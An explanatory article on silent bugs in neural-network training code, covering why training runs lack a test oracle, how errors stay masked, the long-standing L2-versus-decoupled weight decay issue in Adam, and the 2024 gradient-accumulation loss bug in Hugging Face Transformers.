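# Silent bugs in machine learning training code and why they go unnoticed

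## What is a silent bug in training code?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable values called weights. A toy model has thousands of them, and a large language model has billions. A program called the training code sets the weights. It runs examples through the network, measures how far the answers are from the correct ones, and changes the weights slightly to improve the answers. It repeats this thousands or millions of times, so an error in the code affects the final weights.

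A silent bug is an error that makes a program do something other than intended without crashing or showing an error message. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example. A user of TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks, trained a tiny two-category model to 100% accuracy, saved it to disk, loaded it back and measured 50%, which is what guessing would give. No message appeared, and the user found the bug because the script measured accuracy a second time.

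The best-known early statement of the problem is *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), a blog post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy observed that passing a whole number to a function that expects text will often raise an exception. Training code can avoid all such errors and still have its parts arranged wrongly, and then most of the time "it will train but silently work a bit worse". The post gives examples from his experience but no measurements. The concern is older than the post, since *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), a paper on a tool that checks networks before training, cites a small library of such checks from 2017.

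### One training step

The training pipeline is all the code that turns raw data into a trained model. Its central part is a loop, and each pass through the loop is one training step. A network that sorts photographs into ten categories will serve as an example.

A training step starts with a batch, a small group of examples such as 32 photographs with their labels. The code reads and decodes the images, then resizes them to a common size. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent training errors with known causes. In one of them, a script resized every image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of the intended 224 by 224. Each step then had to process about 21 times as many pixels, so training became much slower, but loss and accuracy kept changing normally.

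The next step is data augmentation, which randomly changes the examples to give the network more variety. Flipping photographs left to right is common because, according to the *Image Augmentation* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, it usually leaves the object's category unchanged. But some labels depend on direction, and Karpathy's first example of a silent failure is forgetting to flip the label along with the image. *The Label Consistency Problem in Keypoint Augmentation* (2025), by the makers of the image library Albumentations, describes a current form of this bug. A face dataset may store 68 landmark points in a fixed order, with the person's left eye at position 36 and the right eye at position 45. After a flip, the code has to mirror the coordinates and also swap the two entries. Standard augmentation only mirrors the coordinates, so the network receives a right eye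 labeled as a left one.

The next step is the forward pass, in which the network computes its answers from the batch. Gwardys lists layers that the code defines but never calls, and recurrent layers (layers that read a sequence in order) that treat the batch axis as the time axis and so read 32 unrelated examples as one sequence. Karpathy adds a mistake that makes the results look better. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and an off-by-one indexing error can include that word in its input.

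The code then reduces the errors to one number, the loss. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p* over the batch, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct category. Developers watch the loss curve, the plot of this number against training steps. In language models a mask selects which pieces of text, or tokens, count towards the loss, and the mask can be wrong. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that Amazon runs on the training of newly released models. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the researchers found a mask that left out the token that ends a reply, so the model trained normally on the rest of each conversation but received no training in when to stop.

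The code uses the loss to compute the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, adds each new gradient to the previous ones until the code clears them. One error collected by Jiang and colleagues is a training loop that never clears them, so updates included gradients from earlier batches. Wen and colleagues report a bug that made the gradients of certain weights eight times too large. The software had split the layers of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight processors. It summed these gradients across the processors, then summed the result across them again.

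Last, the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights. Its simplest rule is *w* ← *w* − *ηg*, which subtracts from each weight its gradient *g* times a small number *η*, the learning rate. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses and the network does not learn. If a programmer creates the optimizer and then replaces the network's final layer, the optimizer still holds the discarded layer's weights, and the new layer never changes. Rounding can also cancel an update. Wen and colleagues ran a common optimizer, AdamW, at a learning rate of 0.000005 on weights in bf16, a compact 16-bit number format. The loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old value. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of roughly 0.000005 rounds back to the old value.

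The code around this loop can also contain silent bugs. A schedule lowers the learning rate during training, and Karpathy warns that one copied from a project with a larger dataset can drive the rate to zero too early. Long runs also stop and resume from saved files. In one case that Wen and colleagues traced, the optimizer lost its step count on resuming, and the loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Uninterrupted runs differed from one another by at most 0.02%.

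The code that evaluates a model can also be wrong. During training, it periodically runs the network on validation examples, which it keeps out of training. At the end, developers score the model on benchmarks, public test sets that allow comparison between models. Gwardys found that GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm library, gives a photograph a prediction that depends on which other photographs share its batch. Wen and colleagues found that two training frameworks left out a table of weights when they exported the finished model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so anyone who benchmarked the export would have been scoring a different model from the one in training.

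### Why a training run has no test oracle

Programmers usually catch errors with tests, and a test needs a known right answer. To test a function that squares numbers, a programmer calls it with 3 and checks that it returns 9. The independent source of the correct answer is called the test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. They also describe an implicit oracle that applies to every program, since a crash is wrong whatever the program is for. Silent bugs are errors that the implicit oracle does not catch.

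Unlike the squaring function, a training run has no correct output known in advance. It takes a dataset, a network design and a list of hyperparameters, and produces a set of weights with a certain loss. If the validation loss levels off at 0.31, nobody knows whether a correct program would have reached 0.31 or 0.27. Finding out would require running a program already known to be correct. Gwardys says this is why such code is hard to test.

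Silent bugs also occur in models other than neural networks. In an undated post, *Avoiding bugs in machine learning code*, Ben Kuhn describes an older kind of classifier that scores 0.58 on a scale where he had expected 0.63. The method may not suit the data, or earlier code may be feeding it the wrong inputs. Kuhn worried most about a formula that is approximately right, because a model built on it still beats the simpler alternative but performs worse than it could have.

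Hyperparameters and randomness make the comparison even harder. Developers can easily blame any weak result on hyperparameters, and Jiang and colleagues describe developers who adjust them and rerun the job while the cause lies elsewhere. Results also vary slightly between runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a random generator's sequence and, through it, the initial weights, the order of the examples and the augmentations. Even an earlier run known to be good is therefore an inexact reference.

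Silent bugs are hard to test for even in the libraries beneath the training code, where each function has a documented purpose. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, sorted silent bugs in these libraries into nine types and looked for a general oracle, a way to tell whether a result is correct, for each. They found a full oracle only for wrong gradients, which a program can check numerically by changing an input slightly and measuring how the output changes. Three types have a partial oracle, which runs the same function in two ways and compares the results. For the other five, including plain wrong outputs, a tester has to work out the right answer case by case.

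Some values in a training run are known in advance. An untrained ten-category classifier should give each category a probability of about one tenth, so its first loss should be near −ln(1/10), or 2.30, and Karpathy advises checking that it is. But there is no oracle for the run as a whole. Wen and colleagues describe a framework that transposed some weight matrices (exchanged their rows and columns) when it loaded the open model gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so their dimensions still matched and no error appeared. Training began at a loss of 17.08, whereas with a correct load it begins at 1.48. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have seen the fault at once. Without it, the developer would have seen a loss that started high and came down, as losses normally do, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

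### Bugs, mistaken ideas and faulty hardware

A model can perform poorly even when its code is correct. Jiang and colleagues divide the errors that users introduce into incorrect implementations and inappropriate design choices. Omitting the command that clears the gradients is an incorrect implementation, because the code doesn't do what its author intended. Setting too high a rate of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, is an inappropriate design choice, since the code works as intended but the chosen rate is a mistake.

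Karpathy's list mixes coding errors, such as an off-by-one slip, with poor choices of settings, such as the learning rate and model size. The distinction may not matter much to someone left with a weak model, but it matters a great deal for finding the cause. When code doesn't do what its author intended, a patient comparison with a formula in a paper or another implementation will expose the error. That comparison won't help if the code correctly implements a mistaken idea, which only an experiment or a fresh look at the mathematics will reveal. Weight decay in the Adam optimizer is close to the border between these two kinds of problem, because libraries correctly implemented a formula that people wrongly took to be equivalent to another.

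It is also hard to tell a bug from intended behavior because few people write down what they intended. Tambon and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only bugs that TensorFlow's developers had acknowledged and fixed. A researcher's private training script has no comparable group to confirm what is a bug, and sometimes its author no longer remembers what a line was for.

Hardware faults are a separate problem, though they can look like bugs in the code. A failing processor or a defective driver can corrupt numbers in memory without any error message, and Jiang and colleagues attribute 12% of their 88 cases to hardware. Because the program is correct, reading it won't help, and the remedy is to test and replace machines.

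### Four ways an error stays hidden

A bug is masked when its effect is hidden because the network still learns or because the metric in use does not respond to it. Masking takes four forms, and a single bug can involve more than one.

A network can learn to work around a bug and reach a similar result less efficiently. Karpathy gives the example of code that flips images but not their labels. The network can learn to recognize a flipped image and then flip its own prediction, so it still works "pretty well", although it uses part of its capacity to undo the programmer's mistake. Flipped images are presumably harder to recognize when they show faces, which are nearly symmetrical. Similarly, he says that when code mixes information between the examples in a batch, the network learns to ignore what comes from the other examples.

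*The network optimizes a slightly different objective.* In another of Karpathy's examples, a programmer means to limit the size of the gradients but limits the loss instead. An example whose loss is above the limit then no longer affects the weights, so the network stops learning from the most difficult cases. The mask that dropped the end of each reply is a bug of the same kind. In both cases the loss curve falls, but the network is minimizing something other than what the programmer intended.

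*The network trains on less varied data.* If examples recur too often, or random augmentation keeps making the same changes, the network still fits the data it receives. The training loss may even fall faster, because there is less to fit. Wen and colleagues found resumed runs whose position in the dataset differed from the saved one, which can make a run repeat some examples and skip others. The network performs worse on new cases, but the developer has no record of how well it would have done with the full variety.

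A silent bug damages a property that nobody measures. Benchmark accuracy does not show whether a prediction would change if the same photograph were in a different batch, so GCViT could score respectably despite its bug. Jiang and colleagues describe a more serious case in BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. Copies of certain weights on different processors should have stayed identical but drifted apart, while loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers found the drift while investigating another error.

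## Why was weight decay wrong in Adam for so long?

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Developers adopted it to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits the peculiarities of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. Adam, published in December 2014, became one of the most popular optimizers. For almost three years, the common libraries implemented its weight decay in a way that shrank some weights hundreds of times more than others, even though the responsible line of code was public.

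### Two formulas that agree under SGD

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the optimizer with the simple rule *w* ← *w* − *ηg*. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Fixing Weight Decay Regularization in Adam*, were the first to describe the problem. They trace weight decay to a 1988 paper by Hanson and Pratt, in which the same step also multiplies the weight by a number slightly below 1:

*w* ← (1 − *δ*)*w* − *ηg*

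There is a second way to discourage large weights, the L2 penalty. The developer adds *λ*/2 times the sum of all squared weights to the loss, so that large weights raise it. The derivative of *λw*²/2 is *λw*, so each weight's gradient changes from *g* to *g* + *λw*, and SGD computes

*w* ← *w* − *η*(*g* + *λw*) = (1 − *ηλ*)*w* − *ηg*

This is weight decay with *δ* = *ηλ*. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.001, for example, each step removes 0.01% of the weight. The only difference is the factor *η*, so developers who halve the learning rate also halve the decay unless they double the penalty strength. People came to use the two names interchangeably.

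The penalty is also easy to program, since a library only has to add *λw* to the gradient before passing it to the optimizer. Loshchilov and Hutter found this method in TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, Torch and Lasagne, and they say that SGD methods had inherited it. The penalty already stops being exactly equivalent to weight decay once SGD uses momentum. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones, so the penalty enters the average too.

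### What Adam does to the penalty

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave every weight its own step size. The optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient:

*m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m̂* / (√*v̂* + *ε*)

The default settings are *η* = 0.001, *β*₁ = 0.9 and *β*₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam scales them up to get the corrected values *m̂* and *v̂*. The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. Because Adam divides by √*v̂*, weights with large gradients and weights with small ones both move by roughly *η* per step. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant doesn't change the step, because the constant cancels.

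If the library has already added *λw* to the gradient, Adam divides this penalty by √*v̂* too. A weight then shrinks by roughly *ηλw*/√*v̂* per step instead of *ηλw*, so weights with larger past gradients shrink less.

Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of *λ* fixes this. The optimizer multiplies the gradients by a set of factors *M*, one per weight. The penalty therefore shrinks the weights by *ηλMw*, while weight decay shrinks them by *δw*. These amounts are equal for all possible weights only if every factor in *M* is the same, and then the optimizer no longer adapts to each weight.

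Their remedy, AdamW, keeps the penalty out of the gradient. It computes *m* and *v* from *g* alone and shrinks the weight separately:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m̂* / (√*v̂* + *ε*) − *ηλw*

This is the form in common use. In Loshchilov and Hutter's version, the learning rate schedule also lowers the decay, but the initial learning rate does not multiply it.

For example, two weights both equal 1, but one has a steady gradient of 10 and the other a steady gradient of 0.01. The penalty strength is 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.001. The penalty adds 0.01 to each gradient, making them 10.01 and 0.02. Adam divides each by a running estimate of its size, so both weights move by 0.001. The penalty accounts for about 0.1% of the first update (0.01/10.01) and 50% of the second (0.01/0.02). AdamW instead subtracts 0.00001 from each weight as decay, in addition to the 0.001 step from the gradient.

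Assuming perfectly steady gradients understates the practical effect, because Adam would have moved both weights by 0.001 even without a penalty. Suppose instead that the gradients keep their sizes but change sign at every step, as they might once a weight is near its best value. They then cancel in the average *m*, so on average only the penalty moves the weight. The penalty shrinks the first weight by about 0.000001 per step, a tenth of AdamW's rate, and the second by about 0.0007, about seventy times AdamW's rate.

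Loshchilov and Hutter's decoupled decay can still be read as a penalty. If Adam's divisor for each weight were a fixed number *s*, AdamW would match Adam with a penalty proportional to *sw*². This penalty is heavier on weights with large gradients, which exactly cancels the effect of Adam's division on the decay.

### How much accuracy the penalty cost

Loshchilov and Hutter tested the change on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet32x32, a shrunken version of the 1.2 million images in ImageNet. They used 26-layer residual networks, a standard design for images, with 11.6 and 25.6 million weights.

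They first trained the smaller network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, at many combinations of learning rate and decay strength. They plotted the test errors on a grid with learning rate on one axis and decay on the other. For ordinary SGD, the best combinations lay on a diagonal, as the factor *ηλ* would suggest, so a developer who had found a good pair and changed only one value got worse results. With decoupled decay, the best combinations lined up better with the axes. Even at a learning rate of 1/1024, far from the best, tuning the decay alone now led to a good decay value.

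In Adam's grid, the best results with the L2 penalty were only about as good as those without it. AdamW's best settings did substantially better and rivaled SGD's, and its learning rate and weight decay could be tuned largely independently.

The second experiment trained the larger network for 1,800 epochs at Adam's default learning rate, with 12 penalty strengths for Adam and 7 decay strengths for AdamW. The curves for Adam and AdamW often coincided in the first half of training. AdamW then frequently reached a lower training loss and a lower test error, and its test error was lower even where the two had similar training losses. Loshchilov and Hutter reported a 15% relative improvement on both datasets, which would reduce an error rate of 4.0% to 3.4%.

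They also ran Adam with the penalty and a constant learning rate for 1,800 epochs, and its best result was at most comparable to what AdamW reached on a smaller network in 100 epochs. Some of AdamW's advantage came from its learning rate schedule, which decreased the rate during training.

Separating the two hyperparameters did not make the decay strength portable between projects, because the best value also depended on the length of the run, with longer runs needing less decay. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed dividing the decay strength by the square root of the number of batches in the run. An epoch of ImageNet32x32 is 24 times as long as one of CIFAR-10, so by that rule a value carried over from CIFAR-10 for the same number of epochs would have been roughly five times too large.

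These results covered only image classification with one family of networks, and Loshchilov and Hutter called them preliminary. Gugger and Howard (2018) reported an early independent test in *AdamW and Super-convergence is now the fastest way to train neural nets*, published by fast.ai, an organization that teaches machine learning and maintains its own library. They trained five networks with each optimizer on CIFAR-10, and the average error was 6.06% with Adam and 5.66% with AdamW, about 7% lower. But when they adapted an already trained network to recognize car models, the error was 10.4% with Adam and 10.8% with AdamW, and two kinds of language model did marginally better with plain Adam. The old formula therefore made results worse on some problems and did no visible harm on others.

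### How the flaw stayed hidden

The confusion between the terms "*L*₂ regularization" and "weight decay" goes back to the paper that introduced Adam. Kingma and Ba tested their optimizer on a loss that included a penalty they called "*L*₂ weight decay". Adding the penalty was correct for their purpose, which was to compare several optimizers on the same loss. But anyone who later looked up how to combine Adam with weight decay found this example in the paper and the same method in every library.

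Networks trained with Adam and the penalty also learned well. People noticed that Adam often ended with a slightly higher test error than SGD on images, but they had other explanations for that. Loshchilov and Hutter list some of them, including the idea that Adam settles in "sharp" minima, where the loss rises steeply if the weights change a little. By the time of its 2018 course, fast.ai had cut Adam from the early lessons. Researchers attributed the higher error to the optimizer as a whole, so they had little reason to reread the line that added *λw*.

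Tuning also hid the flaw, as it does with many silent bugs. In Gugger and Howard's tests, the best strength was 0.000001 for the L2 penalty and 0.3 for AdamW's decay. They attribute the gap mainly to Adam's division by the typical gradient size, which is small and so magnifies the penalty. A developer who searched for a good value would have ended up with a penalty too weak to have much effect either way, and could reasonably have concluded that Adam did not need weight decay.

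The same gap made the correction look bad. In the fast.ai forum thread *New AdamW optimizer now available*, one user classifying photographs of plant seedlings scored 0.9770 with the old version and 0.9752 with the new one, "without any intense tuning". Others also got slightly worse results, and one complained that choosing the decay strength was guesswork. They were comparing settings adapted to the old formula over years of use with guesses for the new one, and a difference of 0.0018 may be within the variation between seeds.

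### Whether it was a bug

Loshchilov and Hutter describe the old code as a "dysfunctional" implementation of weight decay, but they also state in bold type that it is a correct implementation of L2 regularization. Both descriptions are accurate. The library did not have a silent bug by definition, because a developer who meant to add the gradient of a penalty did so without error, and a test that compared the code with its documented formula would have passed.

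PyTorch named the setting `weight_decay`, so a user who set it to 0.01 in Adam may have expected all weights to shrink at the same relative rate, which they did not. Library developers and users shared the mistaken belief that L2 regularization and weight decay are equivalent. Redoing the algebra for an optimizer that divides the gradient, as Adam does, takes a few minutes once someone questions that belief.

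PyTorch's developers later made an error that fits the definition better. An older version of PyTorch's documentation page for *Adam* stated that the L2 penalty "follows changes proposed in Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization", the final title of the AdamW paper. In the forum thread *Weight_decay in torch.Adam*, a user pointed out that the source code showed no such change and that a separate AdamW existed. A reply in another thread, *Difference between Adam and AdamW implementation*, confirmed that Adam still used the original L2 method. Anyone who trusted the page was using the old formula, believing it was the new one.

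MosaicML's *Decoupled Weight Decay*, a documentation page for the company's training library, describes even the corrected optimizer, PyTorch's AdamW, as fundamentally bugged because it multiplies the decay by the learning rate. That departs from Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm, in which only the schedule scales the decay. But PyTorch documents its formula and many developers tune for it, so the disagreement is about which formula should be called AdamW.

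### What current optimizers do

The ICLR 2019 version of Loshchilov and Hutter's *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* reports that TensorFlow and PyTorch had implementations of their method. However, PyTorch left the default behavior of its older *Adam* optimizer unchanged. According to PyTorch's current documentation, a value passed to *Adam* as `weight_decay` still adds *λw* to the gradient before the optimizer computes its averages. The default value is 0, so there is no penalty unless the user sets one. A newer option, `decoupled_weight_decay`, switches to the AdamW formula but is off by default.

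In PyTorch, AdamW now runs the same code as Adam with decoupled weight decay turned on. Its default decay strength is 0.01, as PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* shows. Replacing Adam with AdamW in a script that doesn't set a decay strength therefore turns decay on. If the script does set one, the switch changes the formula but keeps a value chosen for the old formula. Neither change causes an error.

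Newer optimizers have mostly kept weight decay separate from the gradient. Apte (2026) notes in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* that since 2025 developers have increasingly adopted Muon in place of AdamW as their main optimizer. Muon replaces the running average of each weight matrix's gradients with the closest matrix that stretches every direction equally, so the size of the gradients drops out, much as it does in Adam. A penalty mixed into the gradient would therefore lose its intended size, and Muon, like AdamW, shrinks the weights in a separate step.

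Apte argues that this form of decay has a defect too. At a constant strength *λ*, training settles where the pull of the gradient balances the pull toward zero, not at the minimum of the loss. For a single weight with loss *a*(*w* − *c*)²/2, SGD ends at *ac*/(*a* + *λ*) instead of *c*. Apte's remedy multiplies the decay by an extra factor, the current learning rate divided by its peak, so decay fades faster than the updates. On a language model with about 932 million weights, Muon with this change reached the best validation loss of standard Muon in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Both runs used the same hyperparameters, including a decay strength of 0.1. Given the history of AdamW, that is a reason for caution, because the two decay formulas may have different best settings.

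The objection makes sense only if decay is not supposed to change the solution, but L2 penalties were originally meant to change it. Researchers working on modern networks have moved away from that purpose. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) concluded that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and instead improves the course of training. In large language models, which are trained on most of their data only once, they found that it lowers the training loss and makes training more stable.

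The reason is normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. If the weights before such a layer double, the layer cancels the doubling and the output stays the same. Shrinking those weights therefore can't make the network's function simpler, but it makes each update matter more, because a step of fixed length turns a short weight vector further than a long one. The gradient is at right angles to this vector, as *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) explains, so a plain gradient step always makes it longer. Decay shortens it again, and the balance between the two brings the weights of all normalized layers to the same rate of turning. Normalization layers don't cancel changes to their own scale factors, which developers usually exempt from decay. Bloomberg applied decay to some of them by mistake while training its language model BloombergGPT.

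Decay in such a network is therefore a way of setting the learning rate. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), two AdamW runs with different learning rates and decay strengths but the same product *ηλ* had nearly identical training losses, although some weights were about twice as large in one run. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) define the effective learning rate as *η* divided by the overall size of a weight matrix. They trained one model with a decay of 0.1 and another with none, and the loss curves differed substantially. When they adjusted only the second model's learning rate at each step to match the first model's effective learning rate, the curves differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 produced by changing only the seed in their reference setup.

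The match depends on the design of the network. In a test that varied the learning rate and the size of the weights together, removing one kind of normalization roughly doubled the mismatch. Then freezing the scale factors in the remaining layers as well raised it to 0.018, about as large as the differences between seeds. The models were small, with 100 million to 1 billion weights. Within those limits, when weight decay silently fails, the loss curve matches that of a run with a somewhat different learning-rate schedule, so a developer can recover the loss by retuning the learning rate without ever finding the bug.

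## How did gradient accumulation miscompute the loss until 2024?

Many implementations of gradient accumulation, a method for training with limited memory, averaged the loss in a way that is correct only if every small batch contains the same number of tokens. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for language models, had this error until October 2024. The developers who publicized it said that most similar programs had it too. Weight decay in Adam went wrong in a similar way, because two formulas that agree under SGD differ under Adam.

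### Why splitting a batch should change nothing

A graphics processor (GPU) has to keep many intermediate results in memory while it computes a gradient, so a large batch may not fit. Gradient accumulation splits the batch into smaller ones. To imitate a batch of 32 examples, for instance, the code runs four batches of 8, adds up their gradients and only then updates the weights. Because this doesn't make training faster, *Gradient accumulation*, a page in Hugging Face's current documentation, recommends the method only when the larger batch doesn't fit.

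The update should be the same as for the full batch, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Suppose the full batch is 32 photographs, split into four small batches of eight, and the loss is the average of the 32 individual losses. Each small batch gives the average of its own eight losses. Adding the four averages gives four times the full-batch loss, so the code divides each average by 4, the number of accumulation steps. Each photograph's loss is then divided by 8 and by 4, which is the same as dividing it by 32.

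With a language model, this last division goes wrong. The model predicts every token of a text, so the loss is an average over tokens, and texts differ in length. The code pads the shorter texts in a batch to the length of the longest and gives the padding a special label, −100, so that the loss function ignores it. Say that there are *G* small batches, and that number *i* has a total loss of *L*ᵢ over *m*ᵢ real tokens. The full batch would have the loss

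(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*_G) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*_G)

but accumulation with the simple division computes

(1/*G*) · (*L*₁/*m*₁ + *L*₂/*m*₂ + … + *L*_G/*m*_G)

The correct loss is the total loss divided by the total number of tokens. Gradient accumulation instead averaged the mean losses of the small batches, which gave a batch with few tokens the same weight as one with many.

For example, one small batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0, and another has 1,000 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0. The mean loss over all 1,010 tokens is (40 + 2,000) / 1,010, or about 2.02, but averaging the two batch means gives 3.0.

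The error affects the model's parameters as well as the displayed loss, because the code computes the gradient from this loss. Each token in the short batch has a weight of 1/10 × 1/2 = 0.05 in the update, and each token in the long one has a weight of 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 0.0005. In a full batch, every token would have a weight of 1/1,010, or about 0.001. The 10 tokens therefore count about 50 times as much as they should, and the 1,000 tokens count about half as much.

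Token counts vary most in fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a task. Developers often mask the user's questions so that only the replies count towards the loss, and a reply can be one word or several pages long. Pretraining, the long first stage, often uses blocks of text of equal length, so every small batch has the same number of tokens and averaging the batch averages gives the exact loss.

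### How the wrong average became the default

Hugging Face added the division by the number of steps to its library in 2018 as a correction. It had just rewritten Google's language model BERT for PyTorch, and users noticed that the new version scored about 42 on a reading test where Google's scored 88. In the discussion *run_squad questions* (ZhaoyueCheng, 2018), a maintainer traced the low score to a typo in the code that prepared the data. The maintainer also noticed that accumulation did not average the loss over the steps, so anyone who turned it on would have had to change other hyperparameters, and added the division. This was correct for that test because the model marks the start and end of an answer in a passage, so every example has the same number of targets.

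Transformers later offered a ready-made training loop called the Trainer, and each model in the library had a default loss function that averaged over the tokens in the batch it received. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that the developers had expected anyone with unusual needs to compute the loss separately. But the Trainer used the default functions because they were convenient. The loss function correctly averaged one batch, and the Trainer correctly combined batches of equal size, so the error appeared only when a developer used both on texts of different lengths.

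Daniel and Michael Han, who make Unsloth, a library for fine-tuning language models, published *Bugs in LLM Training* on 15 October 2024. They credit someone named Zhaofeng with discovering the bug in 2021 and say that Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Hugging Face published its explanation on 16 October and promised a corrected Trainer for 17 October.

Neither account says how people received the report of 2021, but there are several reasons why it could have gone unheeded. To begin with, the error is usually small. For two small batches with mean losses *a* and *b*, a little algebra gives its size:

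average of averages − correct loss = (*a* − *b*)(*m*₂ − *m*₁) / (2(*m*₁ + *m*₂))

The error is proportional to both the difference in mean loss and the difference in length, so it nearly vanishes if either is small. If one small batch has 1,000 tokens with a mean loss of 2.1 and another has 1,100 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, the error is 0.0024. In the forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user training a model to write image captions had a discrepancy of about the same size. The first loss was 4.0953 with four small batches of 16 and 4.0978 with sixteen small batches of 4. Few people would look for a bug because of a difference in the third decimal place.

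Few people were likely to see even that much, since developers use accumulation when the full batch doesn't fit in memory, so they can't easily run it for comparison. According to Daniel and Michael, a popular explanation among those who did see a gap was that rounding errors built up as the code added the gradients, but researchers who added them in a more precise number format saw the same gap.

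Some people also defended the averaging. In *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user of Hugging Face's forum asked whether it was "plain wrong". The reply was that the loss already averages over the examples in a batch, so averaging over the accumulation steps is the "natural extension". That is true for images, but not for text when batches contain different numbers of tokens. The chipmaker Cerebras documented the correct rule in *Training with number of tokens loss scaling*, which tells users to count tokens over the entire batch when accumulating gradients, but someone using Transformers would have had no reason to read it.

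Transformers keeps a separate copy of much of its code for each model, so the correction also had to go into every copy, as a reader pointed out in the Hacker News discussion of the Unsloth post. Hugging Face described the faulty loss as mostly a default that users should replace, which may be why nobody there had treated it as urgent.

### What the tests measured

Daniel and Michael first reproduced the discrepancy. They kept the effective batch at 16 texts and split it into small batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or all 16. The training loss was higher with more accumulation steps. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, so that the code only added up the losses, the curves for all the splits coincided. If rounding had been responsible, the curves should still have differed, so the fault had to be in the denominator.

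They also checked whether the trained weights differed, using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter. They trained an adapter with each split and measured its distance from the full-batch adapter (the square root of the summed squared differences between the weights). The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps increased.

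It is hard to judge whether 0.0286 is large, because the post gives neither the overall size of the adapter's weights nor the distance between two runs that differ only in their seed. Its figures are also somewhat inconsistent. Daniel and Michael attribute a distance of 0.0068 to rounding alone, but also write that their corrected code reduces the error more than tenfold, which would leave less than 0.003. The test does show that the splits led to different weights, and that more splitting led to a larger difference.

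Two weeks later, Zachary Mueller, who worked on the correction at Hugging Face, published a second set of tests in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024). Mueller trained SmolLM-135M, a language model with 135 million weights, on between 500 and 600 passages from Wikipedia. Accumulating gradients over two batches of 4 texts gave a loss curve close, but not identical, to that of a single batch of 8.

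In the corrected code, the loss function adds up the token losses instead of averaging them, then divides by a total token count that the training loop supplies. The loop gets this count by loading all the small batches of an update and counting their tokens before it processes the first one. With both changes, the two curves agreed to about five decimal places.

Training on several GPUs caused the same problem, because each GPU handles its own share of the texts without the other GPUs' token counts. This can happen even without accumulation. If one GPU has 10 tokens and another has 1,000, averaging their two results gives 3.0, as in the earlier example. muellerzr had the GPUs exchange their token counts before computing the loss. PyTorch averages gradients across GPUs, so the code also multiplies the loss by the number of GPUs to cancel that division. The post leaves readers to decide whether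 the exchange is worth the extra time at every update, since skipping it still gave results much closer to the reference than before.

The published code has its own silent bug. A language model predicts the next token, so its labels must be shifted by one position relative to the input, but this code shifts them twice, first in the function that assembles the batches and again in the loss function. At the fifth position of a text, the model is therefore trained to predict the seventh token instead of the sixth. The comparison could not expose this bug because the full-batch and accumulated runs used the same wrong labels, so their curves could still coincide.

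The script for eight GPUs contains a second likely mistake. To save time, such scripts let the GPUs exchange gradients only after the last small batch of an update. The published script instead turns the exchange off for the last small batch and leaves it on for the others. Each GPU would then apply gradients that the others lack, and the copies of the model could diverge. If the published script produced the eight-GPU results, they are weaker evidence than the single-GPU results.

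### Whether the wrong loss is always too high

Daniel and Michael also offered a proof that simple accumulation always gives a higher loss than the full batch. They take four texts in two small batches and replace each text's total loss with one average value. That value then cancels, and with *M*₁ and *M*₂ as the token counts of the two small batches, the ratio of the accumulated loss to the full-batch loss is

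(*M*₁ + *M*₂)² / (4*M*₁*M*₂)

This ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if *M*₁ = *M*₂. The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that every text has the same total loss, regardless of length. A text of 10 tokens would then have 100 times the loss per token of a text of 1,000 tokens, so giving short texts too much weight would always raise the average.

Without the assumption, the accumulated loss can be too high or too low. With two small batches, it is too high if the batch with fewer tokens has the higher mean loss, and too low if that batch has the lower one. For example, if the 10 tokens have a mean loss of 1.0 and the 1,000 tokens a mean loss of 2.0, the average of averages is 1.5, while the correct loss is about 1.99.

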